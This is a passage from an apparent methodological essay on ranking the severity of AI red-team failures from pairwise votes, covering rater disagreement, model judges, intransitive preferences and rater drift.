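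Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the same images to test whether each group of raters gave higher scores to the more severe ones. Groups of Black raters did so least reliably when severity was judged by the rest of the crowd, but they no longer came last when it was judged by trained raters with written guidelines. Crowd-BT in effect uses the crowd as its standard, so it could give less weight to raters whom the trained raters would agree with. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measure to exclude groups.

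A minority can also be mistaken, and this is hard to detect in small samples. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, had only three annotators per post and notes that a 2–1 split might just mean that one annotator misread the post. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the lynching conversation, a study needs about 33 raters per group. *DICES Dataset* (2023) had much larger pools, but it still acknowledges that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

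A red team can't afford 33 raters from every group for every case. It can instead fit separate scores for each large group and have somebody read every case near the top of any group's list. This takes some reading time but doesn't require the team to decide in advance which group is right. For factual questions, such as whether an exploit works, grouping raters by expertise is better than grouping them by demographics.

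Experts and crowdworkers also disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each judged for overall preference by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Among comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Yet when Jha used the votes to rank the six models that had written the responses, experts and crowdworkers produced the same ranking. Their disagreements had largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would almost certainly change the order of a 20-model ranking. In a ranking of 100 test cases, neighbours are even closer together and each case gets far fewer votes, so the choice of raters could matter even though both groups ranked the six models the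 same way.

### Consistent but not necessarily right

Language models are often more consistent raters than people, but they can agree without being right. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three leading models judged whether users in a set of conversations intended harm. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for the models.

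A judge can be consistent without measuring severity, for example by always calling the longer response more severe. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, a single Bradley–Terry order agrees with one model's votes on 98% of the pairs of harms. The order broadly follows the severity that the researchers intended, but they did not test it against human votes. The 98% agreement is therefore evidence that the model has a stable order, but it leaves open whether people would accept that order.

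A model judge's consistency may depend on the set-up. Jha tested three fairly small open models as judges and found that swapping the positions of two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When the answer format changed but not the prompt, one judge agreed with itself only 47% of the time. Nearly all the reversals went in the same direction, so asking again in the same format would have repeated the bias. All three judges agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

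The study in which students ranked the harmfulness of small models' responses provides a more direct test of accuracy. On 85 prompts, Atil and colleagues could compare students and large models with two experts, using the same 0-to-1 measure of agreement as before:

| Rater | Agreement with experts | Agreement with students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.66 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
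| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The models' agreement with one another, at 0.68 to 0.78, was higher than their agreement with the experts. They also labelled fewer responses harmful than people did. In one case, Llama rated a response that only set the scene for a robbery as worse than one that explained how to approach the victim. The experts were two of the study's authors, and all three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Still, they show that agreement among models can be a poor guide to agreement with people.

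Adding models helps less than it seems to, because similar training can give them similar errors. The design effect applies here too, so if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, five models provide less information than two independent ones. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found, however, that any two of its model annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples.

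Some recent harm rankings still depend on model judges with little human checking. *HarmProfile* ranks 23 leading models by combining votes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with scores from an automated grader. The votes and scores have a correlation of only 0.41. The study averages them, which would reduce random error if both measured severity. If one partly measures something else, such as how detailed a response is, the average still includes that error.

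One way to decide whether a model can replace human raters is to test how closely it matches them, allowing for how much they differ among themselves. This fails if the humans hardly agree. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), a model that answered at random began to pass such a test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above. The images that Rastogi and colleagues studied would barely qualify, if the two measures are comparable. In simulations with a large and a small group of raters, a model that followed the small group rarely passed, so a model that passes is likely to miss what the majority misses.

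Telling a model which group's view to represent only somewhat improves its match with that group's ratings. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model each group's age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation between the model's ratings and the group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23. A larger model might do better.

Models sometimes correctly judge cases that people get wrong. In the study of harmful intent, a review of the 91 conversations on which the human and model majorities differed found two systematic kinds of human error. A disagreement between people and a model therefore doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but it is a reason to review the case.

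### Correcting model votes with human ones

A team can use a small human sample to estimate a model's bias and subtract it. This method is called prediction-powered inference. People and the model both judge a random sample of pairs, and the model alone judges many more. The corrected estimate is

model's share on the large set + (human share − model's share on the sample)

Suppose the model judges 2,000 random pairs of a fraud and a privacy failure, and picks the fraud as worse in 70% of them. On another 200 random pairs, each also judged by a different person, the model picks the fraud 72% of the time and people pick it 58%. The correction is 58 − 72 = −14 percentage points, so the estimate is 70 − 14 = 56%.

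The value of the model's votes depends on how often the model agrees with people. If they gave the same answer on 80% of the shared pairs, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points, hardly better than the 3.5 from the human votes alone. The highest agreement possible here is 86%, because the two shares differ by 14 points. At that level, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, the same as from about 350 human votes alone. Below a certain level of agreement, a team may as well spend its money on human votes instead.

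The correction applies to averages, so a severity ranking needs a separate correction for each kind of harm. The team can fit Bradley–Terry scores to the model's votes, then use the human votes to move all the frauds or all the privacy failures up or down together. If the model's votes on a single fraud are wrong, that fraud will still be misplaced relative to the others. Cases near the top of the list or a tier boundary should therefore get their own human votes.

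The human sample also needs to include the people whose judgement matters. A correction based mostly on one group moves the model towards that group's view, including any bias its members share. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tests a form of correction that starts with a uniform sample, then collects more human answers where the model makes more mistakes. In simulations, this gave more precise estimates for a minority group than uniform sampling did, especially when the group was small and few human answers could be collected. Uniform sampling remained slightly better for the majority. An initial sample of more than 100 answers brought little further benefit, so a team with 300 human votes could use the first 100 on random pairs and most of the rest where the model has misjudged a group's views.

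## Preferences that form cycles

A severity score places each test case at a point on a line. If most raters call A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no placement agrees with all three majorities. Transitivity rules out such cycles, and it has three common forms for votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 70% against C. Each form then sets a minimum for A's share against C:

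| Form of stochastic transitivity | A's share against C must be at least | Minimum here | A share that satisfies this form but no stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 50% | 55% |
| Moderate | the smaller of the other two shares | 60% | 65% |
| Strong | the larger of the other two shares | 70% | 75% |

At 45%, even weak transitivity fails, and the three cases form a cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model imposes strong transitivity and also fixes A's share against C. Odds multiply, so A's odds against C must be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, a share of 78%. Thurstone's model with equal spreads also gives 78%. Votes can therefore contradict both models without forming a cycle. If A's share against C is 55%, the order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but no set of scores in either model reproduces the votes.

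### Where cycles come from

Chance produces many cycles when votes are few. In the pool of 100 evenly spaced cases, the win probabilities follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so any cycle in the votes is due to chance. If a team collects one vote on each pair among three neighbouring cases, the votes form a cycle about 25% of the time, the same rate as coin tosses. With 101 votes on each pair, the majorities still form a cycle about 21% of the time.

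Combining the votes of consistent raters can also produce a cycle. Suppose A is the walnut recipe, B reveals a customer's home address and C recommends a fraudulent investment. One rater cares most about injury, then privacy, then money, and so ranks the cases ABC from most to least severe. The second cares about privacy, then money, then injury, and ranks them BCA. The third cares about money, then injury, then privacy, and ranks them CAB. Two of the three rate A worse than B, two rate B worse than C, and two rate C worse than A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and 3,000 raters with the same mix of priorities would produce the same cycle.

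One person's choices can form a cycle if their priorities change between sessions. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine an academic who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

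If every rater has a consistent order, each agrees with at most two of the statements "A is worse than B", "B is worse than C" and "C is worse than A", so the shares of raters who agree with each statement cannot add up to more than 200%. The three raters above reach this limit. Shares of 90%, 90% and 30% add up to 210%, so some of those answers must come from slips or from raters without a consistent order, even though the majorities are transitive, with 70% judging A worse than C.

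A single rater can also produce a cycle by attending to different dimensions in different pairs. Suppose a rater grades injury and reach (the number of people affected) as follows:

| Case | Injury | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a rater considers injury more important than reach but doesn't trust a difference of one grade in injury. The rater picks the case with the worse injury if the grades differ by more than one, and otherwise the case with the wider reach. If injury worsens by one grade from A to B and again from B to C, while reach narrows each time, the rater picks A over B and B over C because of reach, but C over A because of injury. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described this rule with job applicants who differed in intelligence and experience.

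Tversky tested the idea with five gambles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, and the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. From 18 students, he selected eight whose answers in a preliminary session suggested a cycle, and each compared all ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time between neighbouring gambles, but chose the better odds 85% of the time between the two extremes. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, so a team can't find such raters by asking them.

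Regenwetter and colleagues dispute how common such cycles are. They point out that Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution, and that a 1985 reanalysis found only one significant violation. They then tested whether each of Tversky's eight students could have had a consistent order at every moment but changed it between choices. Only one student's choices significantly contradicted this.

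The student described above shows why the two tests differ. Any single order agrees with at most four of that student's five preferences around the cycle, so the five shares could add up to at most 400% if every choice came from some consistent order, but they add up to 410%. By Regenwetter and colleagues' test, chance would produce a departure at least this large about a third of the time.

In a new experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected, only one showed significant violations of transitivity. This suggests that few people contradict themselves systematically, at least with gambles. But a rater whose priorities keep changing can still produce majorities that form a cycle, which is just as much of a problem for a ranking. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people trade dimensions off against one another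 with explanations in which they don't.

### Telling the sources apart

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are sets of three cases whose votes form a cycle. If a rater judges every pair among n cases once, and case i wins w(i) of its votes, the number of circular triads is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over all cases i of w(i) × (w(i) − 1)/2

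The first term counts all sets of three cases. In every set without a cycle, exactly one case beats the other two, and the second term counts those sets.

Three cases form three pairs, which a rater can judge in eight ways. Two of those ways are cycles, called circular triads, so a rater who answers at random produces one in about a quarter of the sets of three. Ten cases contain 120 such sets, which gives 30 circular triads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. A rater with five circular triads is clearly not answering at random, but a rater with 27 may be.

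The number of circular triads is a poor measure of how far votes are from a consistent order. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an ordered list of 102 numbers in which one pairwise comparison is reversed. If the two numbers are two places apart, the reversal creates one circular triad, but if they are at opposite ends, it creates 100. In their experiment, the student with significant violations had 29 circular triads out of 200 in one set of gambles and 46 in another. Another student had 49, but their choices fitted a mixture of consistent orders perfectly.

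A likelihood test measures the strength of the evidence instead. It fits win probabilities to the votes twice, once without restriction and once requiring them to be transitive. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits. Suppose A wins 13 of 20 votes against B, B wins 13 of 20 against C, and C wins 12 of 20 against A. The best transitive fit treats A and C as practically tied, which gives a statistic of 0.81. Rejecting transitivity at the 5% level requires about 2.7, so this cycle could easily be chance. With the same percentages, the team would need 68 votes on each pair to reject transitivity.

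A team with too few votes may miss a cycle, so failing to find one is not evidence that there is none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the test by assuming that weak transitivity fails somewhere and requiring the votes to disprove this. For each set of three cases, the test measures how far the votes are from the nearest cycle. The smallest of these distances must exceed 4.23 to conclude with 95% confidence that weak transitivity holds.

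The four-case example with 20 votes per pair doesn't pass the test, even though it has no cycle and fits Bradley–Terry closely. In the nearest cycle, B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and A is worse than C. Reaching it only requires treating two pairs that split 13 to 7 as ties, a distance of 3.66. With the same percentages, about 24 votes per pair would be enough to pass. Toyoda's threshold is the same for any number of cases, but the test requires an equal number of votes on every pair, so a red team could realistically run it only on a small subset, such as the candidates for the top of the list.

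### Splitting the votes in two

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method that splits the votes into a part consistent with a ranking and a part that forms cycles. It starts with each case's lead in a pair, which is its share of the votes minus the other case's share. If A wins 70% of the votes against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 60% against A, the leads around the cycle are 40, 40 and 20 percentage points.

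If the leads were differences between scores, they would add up to zero around the cycle, because each case's score would be added once and subtracted once. Here they add up to 100 points. The method assigns a third of that, 33.3 points, to each pair as the cyclic part. Subtracting it leaves A ahead of B by 6.7 points, B ahead of C by 6.7 and A ahead of C by 13.3, which is consistent with the order A, B, C.

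That order accounts for very little of the votes. The cyclicity ratio is the sum of the squared cyclic parts divided by the sum of the squared leads, here 3,333/3,600, or 0.93. With more cases, least squares gives the scores whose differences best fit all the leads, and the remainder is the cyclic part. If every pair has the same number of votes, these scores give the same order as Borda scores.

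Jiang and colleagues tried this on six films, using ratings from Netflix customers, and got a cyclicity ratio of 0.30. Only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, had a cyclic part larger than its difference in scores. Different ranking methods also put those two films in different orders, so the order of one pair can be unreliable even when the overall ratio is low.

The ratio needs a baseline too. If all votes were coin tosses and every pair had the same number of votes, the average ratio for n cases would be (n − 2)/n, which is 0.67 for six cases and 0.98 for 100. A large pool with few votes will therefore look highly cyclic even if its true order is consistent. Lopsided votes also inflate the ratio, because a lead can't exceed 100 points. If A wins 95% of votes against B and B wins 95% against C, Bradley–Terry predicts that A will win 99.7% against C, but HodgeRank still gives a ratio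 of 0.08. Using log-odds instead of leads avoids this, though unanimous pairs then need an adjustment because their log-odds are infinite.

HodgeRank can also separate cycles of three from longer loops that appear only when some pairs have no votes. If nearly all the inconsistency is in cycles of three, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the order of closely ranked items, such as the 27th, 28th and 29th, may be unreliable, but that the order of widely spaced items, such as the 4th, 60th and 100th, is sound. If there is substantial inconsistency in longer loops, even the order of widely spaced items may be wrong.

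None of these statistics shows why a cycle exists. For that, the same raters have to judge all three pairs, preferably twice:

| Source | Individual raters' answers | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Occasional cycles that change when the pairs come back | The cycle disappears |
| Aggregation | Mostly consistent orders that differ between raters | The cycle remains |
| Switching dimensions | The same cycle when the pairs come back | The cycle remains |

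A few cycles in an individual rater's judgements are normal. If raters accidentally reverse 10% of their answers, about 9% of those with a perfectly consistent order will still produce a cycle when they compare three test cases in pairs.

### Thurstone's reversed pair and the discarded NIST relations

When Thurstone's students compared the two most serious offences directly, 56% called homicide worse than rape. But rape ranked higher on the fitted scale, which also uses the comparisons with the other 17 offences.

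This contradiction can arise without a cycle. Homicide won the direct vote, so strong transitivity would require it to do at least as well as rape against every other offence. But rape scored higher overall, so it must have done better against at least one of them. The recorded votes therefore violate strong transitivity, though the majorities may all fit one order. Perhaps students disagreed more about homicide, which would make its wins against minor offences less lopsided and lower its score.

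Thurstone acknowledged that the reversal might reflect unreliable data. With 266 students, the standard error of the 56% is about three percentage points, so the result is only about two standard errors from an even split. A team with a similar result at the top of its list should report the two cases as tied or collect more votes on that pair.

None of the 12 experts in the NIST study produced a cycle, but the study's method, binary insertion, could not have revealed one. It skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers, so raters have no chance to contradict those answers.

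The contradictions appeared when Mell and colleagues combined the 12 orders. For each pair of vulnerability types, they counted the votes for "more severe", "less severe" and "equal", and replaced every two opposing votes with one vote for "equal". They then added the winning relations to a graph one at a time, starting with those with the most support. They left out any relation that would have closed a cycle, which discarded 130 of the 2,145 relations, or 6.1%.

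The 6.1% figure may include more than cycles of the kind that the three raters produced, because equal votes can also cause contradictions. If A equals B and B equals C, a majority for A over C closes a loop, which easily happens when several small differences add up to a noticeable one. The finished graph put the 66 types into 16 ordered sets, each with between one and 12 types of equal severity, so the experts' votes in effect supported tiers rather than a full order.

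### What cycles do to sample size

If a cycle is real, an algorithm that waits until one case has clearly beaten all the others may never stop, because each case loses to another. An algorithm that assumes the cases have a consistent order may stop with an arbitrary answer. Suppose a knockout tournament has three cases, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. Extra votes make each match more reliable, but the winner still depends on which cases meet first.

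An algorithm that assumes transitivity can skip comparisons. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) extends the assumption to votes in which raters may call two cases equal, and shows that the worst-case number of votes its algorithm needs under this assumption grows only in proportion to n ln n for n cases. If the assumption is wrong, the skipped comparisons may be the ones that would have revealed the error.

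Partial violations of transitivity also weaken the guarantees. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a relaxed version of strong transitivity, in which A's margin over C (its win rate minus 50%) may be up to γ times smaller than the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. If A wins 60% against B, B wins 70% against C and A wins 55% against C, γ has to be at least 4. Beat the Mean, an algorithm that finds the most severe case, has a proven upper limit on the number of votes that grows with γ⁶, which is 4,096 here. The guarantee is then of little use, although the algorithm may need far fewer votes in practice.

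Finding a full order can take many comparisons even under strong transitivity. Suppose 100 cases are all tied, except that the worst always beats the mildest. This satisfies strong transitivity, but an algorithm has to find the one decisive pair among 4,950. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that, for this reason, even an approximate order of n cases can require a number of comparisons that grows with n². An approximate Borda order requires only on the order of n log n comparisons, with no assumption about transitivity, because one unusual pair hardly affects a case's average win rate.

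Borda scores always exist, but a cycle can leave them tied. If A, B and C each win 70% of votes against the next case in the cycle, all three have a Borda score of 0.50. The team then needs a cap on votes, as with any other tie.

### Near-duplicates that change the order

Adding near-duplicates of one case to the pool can decide which other case has the highest Borda score. Suppose the team takes the 70% cycle and adds three reworded versions of one case. The copies split votes evenly with the original and with one another, and do exactly as well as the original against the other two cases:

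| Pool | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With three more copies of A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| With three more copies of B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| With three more copies of C | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With three more copies of C, for example, B faces four opponents it beats 70% of the time and one, A, it beats 30% of the time. Its score is (4 × 0.70 + 0.30)/5 = 0.62. B has moved from a three-way tie to first place, although no rater has changed their mind. A tester who submits many variants of one successful jailbreak could cause this by accident.

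Adding cases can also change the order when there is no cycle. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, X won a majority against both other cases, but Y had the higher Borda score, 0.65 against 0.575. Adding three more copies of Y reduces Y's score to 0.56 and raises X's to 0.59, so X moves ahead. Under strong transitivity, adding cases can change the scores but never reverses the order, because the more severe of two cases does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

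Bradley–Terry scores have the same weakness when the votes violate the model, since they give the same order as Borda scores when every pair gets the same number of votes. A team can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates, or by averaging each case's results within a failure mode before averaging across modes. It can also test for the problem by recomputing the ranking, leaving out one failure mode at a time. If two cases near the top swap places, their order depends on the choice of pool.

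### Choosing a remedy

Putting all the cases in a cycle into one tier, without ordering them, works well when they are similar in severity. But if the mildest of 100 cases beats the worst, and every other majority follows the severity order, all 100 cases would fall into one tier. The team should first check whether that result is due to chance. If it is real but isolated, it is better to leave it out of the ranking and report it, as Mell and colleagues did with their weaker relations, than to give up the tiers.

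When raters switch between dimensions, separate rankings for each dimension are more useful. In the example with injury and reach, raters who judge only injury would put C first, and raters who judge only reach would put A first. Neither ranking contains a cycle. Adding the grades with equal weights gives A 8, B 7 and C 6. Counting injury three times gives A 12, B 13 and C 14, which reverses the order.

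Ranking each dimension separately can also help when raters are individually consistent but have different priorities, as long as they agree within each dimension. If they disagree even about which injury is worse, the team should instead rank the cases separately for each group of raters.

Reporting the cycle is the simplest remedy, and it is often enough when only a few top-ranked cases are involved. The team can list the three percentages and state that the cases have no agreed order. If all three are serious, the engineers can fix all of them or start with the easiest. Reporting every cycle is impractical when there are hundreds, and most of them will be due to chance. The team can then report only the cycles that persist after extra votes and would change what it fixes first.

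## Raters whose judgement changes over time

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how a rater, or a pool of raters, judges. The vote counts in the earlier sections are based on win probabilities that stay the same throughout a study, but drift can change them. A few thousand votes can take weeks to collect, and a team that keeps adding test cases to its list may still be using votes from a year ago.

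Drift has a direction, unlike random inconsistency. A rater who calls the walnut case worse than the voucher case 80% of the time in both March and June is inconsistent but has not drifted. If the share falls to 60% in June and stays there, the rater has drifted. The CVSS users who rescored flaws after nine months seem to have been inconsistent rather than to have drifted, since their scores rose about as often as they fell.

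Drift takes several forms:

| Form | Example | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing strictness | A rater starts to find every failure more serious | None, if both cases seem equally more serious |
| Fatigue | A rater skims and guesses late in a session | Win probabilities move towards 50% |
| Dulling by exposure | After 300 violent stories, violence no longer shocks | Violent cases lose votes to other kinds |
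| New weights | After a data leak in the news, privacy matters more | Privacy cases gain votes from other kinds |
| Turnover in the pool | Students leave and nurses join | Depends on how the newcomers' views differ |
| Changed views in society | An offence loses its stigma over decades | Some kinds of case slowly rise or fall |

### What cancels and what does not

Suppose raters become stricter, so that every case seems s units more severe on the Bradley–Terry scale. The difference between two cases is then

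(λi + s) − (λj + s) = λi − λj

When raters drift, the main advantage of comparisons over ratings is that a uniform shift in a rater's judgement doesn't affect the results. If a rater starts to see every case as more severe by the same amount, the difference in perceived severity between two cases stays the same. The win probability depends only on this difference, so it doesn't change either. With ratings, a case judged after the shift would score higher than an equally severe case judged before it.

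The shift does not cancel when raters judge whether a single case is unacceptable, because the case seems more severe but the threshold stays the same. For a case exactly at the threshold, a shift of s = 0.5 raises the chance that a rater calls it unacceptable from 50% to 62%. The line between acceptable and unacceptable cases can therefore move even when the severity ranking does not change.

The effect of fatigue doesn't cancel out. If tired raters perceive only a fraction k of each difference in severity, the log-odds that they rate case i as more severe than case j become k × (λi − λj), where λi and λj are the severities of the two cases. With a difference of 1 and a k of 0.5, the probability that raters pick the more severe case falls from 73% to 62%. The order stays the same, but the team needs about 3.6 times as many votes to establish it.

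A change in raters' weights can reverse the order of two cases. Suppose the walnut case scores 3 for injury and 0 for privacy, while a case that reveals a home address scores 1 for injury and 3 for privacy. In March, raters give injury a weight of 1 and privacy a weight of 0.5. The totals are 3 and 2.5, so the walnut case wins 62% of votes. By June, privacy has a weight of 1. The totals are 3 and 4, and the walnut case wins 27%. A team that pools equal numbers of votes from both months gets 45%, which is wrong for both.

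### When grave cases become rare

When a red team's worst failures get fixed, its raters see fewer grave cases in later batches. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of how people respond to this kind of change. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

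The same thing happened with more complex judgements. In one study, 48 students decided whether faces were threatening. In another, 84 students decided whether to approve 240 research proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In further studies with dots, the effect persisted despite an explicit warning and an instruction to be consistent. It also persisted despite a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students, though the bonus seems to have weakened it.

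People who judge whether test cases are unacceptable may likewise become stricter as the worst failures disappear. The share of cases they call unacceptable could then stay level while the AI system improves. Pairwise comparisons should be less vulnerable, because the shift applies to both cases in a pair. But Levari and colleagues asked about one item at a time, so their studies don't test this directly.

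One explanation is that people judge an item by where it falls within the range of recent items and how it ranks among them. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite a later experiment in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also became more extreme. A red team could therefore try including a few very severe cases in every batch. Albrecht and Spektor also point out that the effect appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

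Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people searching images for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. A rater looking for one dangerous line in a long transcript may therefore overlook it more often as such lines become rarer.

### Examination markers over days and weeks

Exam boards have studied drift for decades because a change in a marker's strictness is unfair to some candidates. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, review several earlier studies:

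| Markers | Change over the marking period |
|---|---|
| 10 markers of writing by 8,285 schoolchildren, over one week | Nine became stricter and one more lenient |
| 78 markers of English writing, over several weeks | Slightly stricter on average by the end |
| 101 markers, checked with 28 essays | A small proportion drifted, in both directions |
| Markers of England's national curriculum tests | No common direction, but large changes within individuals |

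Baird and colleagues also analysed geography and psychology exams from three years. They found no drift within a marking period, but markers who were strict one year were not reliably strict the next. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay markers drifted towards the average over five periods.

Drift can improve judgements. In the National Assessment Agency's *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), new markers of a short writing task started out too strict and had become about half a mark more lenient by the fifth check, which brought them closer to the experts' marks. The markers knew they could lose the job for poor marking, so unmonitored markers might behave differently.

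Most of these studies used ordinary exam data, in which a change in marks could also come from a change in the candidates. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, avoided this problem by placing the same videos among the live candidates in a medical exam. Some examiners saw a given video early in their session and others saw it late. The average score was 19.9 for videos seen early and 18.6 for those seen late, on a scale from 6 to 27. Since the performances were identical, the difference must have come from a change in the examiners. The drift did not show up in an analysis of all the scores from the exam, so a team that looks only at its ordinary votes could miss a similar effect.

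In other medical exams that Yeates and colleagues cite, scores rose by 0.88% per station in one and fell by 0.14% in another. Correcting for drift with an estimate from a different study could therefore make the error worse.

All these results concern strictness, which largely cancels out when a rater compares two cases. Changes in attention matter more for a severity ranking, but there is less evidence about them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines data from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 small photographs. One worker was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered, yet passed eight of ten attention checks. This shows that attention checks can miss such declines, but not that the declines are common, because this worker was chosen as a clear example and accuracy across all workers was 94.9%.

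### Repeated labels

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, asked 16 crowdworkers to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer about whether a text was offensive 74.4% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed about the 50 texts, so raters would probably repeat their answers more often on ordinary texts.

That figure could arise without any drift. If every worker had a fixed opinion about each text but mistakenly gave the opposite answer 15% of the time, two answers to the same text would match 1 − 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 74%, of the time. The same problem applies to the NIST expert who redid the whole task, since two attempts alone can't distinguish a changed view from carelessness.

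The team can also check whether the changes mostly go one way, and whether agreement keeps falling as the interval grows. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of word matching in translations in which consistency fell steadily as the interval grew from one week to two weeks to one month. Memory may explain part of such a fall, because people who remember their first answer can repeat it.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used the first check in a study of an irritating turn of phrase. Two annotators each judged 80 hidden repeats. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which suggests no drift. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away, which is too few changes to tell whether there was drift. But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on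 different days, and a small set of repeats can miss a change of that size.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in eight batches. Agreement between the annotators declined over time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Two annotators also gave the same label in increasingly long runs, as though they were labelling without thinking. The timing wasn't experimentally assigned, and annotators who labelled a tweet in the same minute might have been discussing it, so changes in their judgement over time may explain only part of the difference.

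No published study appears to have measured drift in pairwise votes on the severity of AI failures. The closest evidence comes from ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator scored the same neutral AI reply about a celebrity 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. It adds that most widely used human preference datasets contain too few repeated judgements to show how common this is.

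The share of attacks that succeeded against Anthropic's Claude rose from under 3% to about 20% between Ford and colleagues' two rounds of ratings, but the model and the pool of raters had both changed. A uniformly stricter pool can't explain all the results, because the success rates for two of the four model families fell, but a pool that cared more about some harms and less about others might. The second round's raters could have rated a sample of the first round's responses, which would have separated the effect of changing the raters from that of changing the models.

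### Seventy years of crimes

The longest record of change in severity judgements comes from repeating Thurstone's comparisons of crimes. For *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited* (2000), Stone gave 260 college students the same 171 pairs of crimes, with the same definitions, about 70 years after Thurstone. The new scale correlated 0.51 with the old one. Bootlegging fell the most in severity, and seduction also fell. Vagrancy still ranked lowest, but homicide had replaced rape as the most serious crime, as it already had in Clyde Coombs's 1966 replication.

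A correlation of 0.51 is low for rankings based on more than 250 people each, though Stone calls it surprising stability. With that many judges, sampling error can explain only a small part of the difference between the rankings. Some of the difference may reflect the choice of students or the changing meaning of words such as "seduction". A stored test case keeps the same wording, but its readers may come to understand it differently.

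Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students compare ten crimes and got scales quite similar to both Thurstone's and Coombs'. However, most of the averages combined distinct subgroups of students, who divided the crimes into sets that they did not treat as comparable. Such an average can change when the subgroups' shares of the pool change, even if no rater changes their mind. This could happen within weeks if a red team replaces half its raters.

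### Adaptive pairing and Elo

Adaptive pairing makes drift harder to detect because the pairs change along with the raters. Suppose the two cases in a pair differ by an average of 2 units in the first week and 0.3 units in the fourth, when the algorithm has narrowed the pool to cases of similar severity. The more severe case's share of votes falls from 88% to 57% even if the raters don't tire. If they do, the share falls further, and a model without a term for time attributes the whole decline to the cases being closer in severity.

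Fatigue affects the pairs that already need the most votes, which are those closest in severity. For a severity difference of 0.3, the Hoeffding bound requires about 270 votes at 95% confidence. If tired raters perceive only half that difference, it requires about 1,070.

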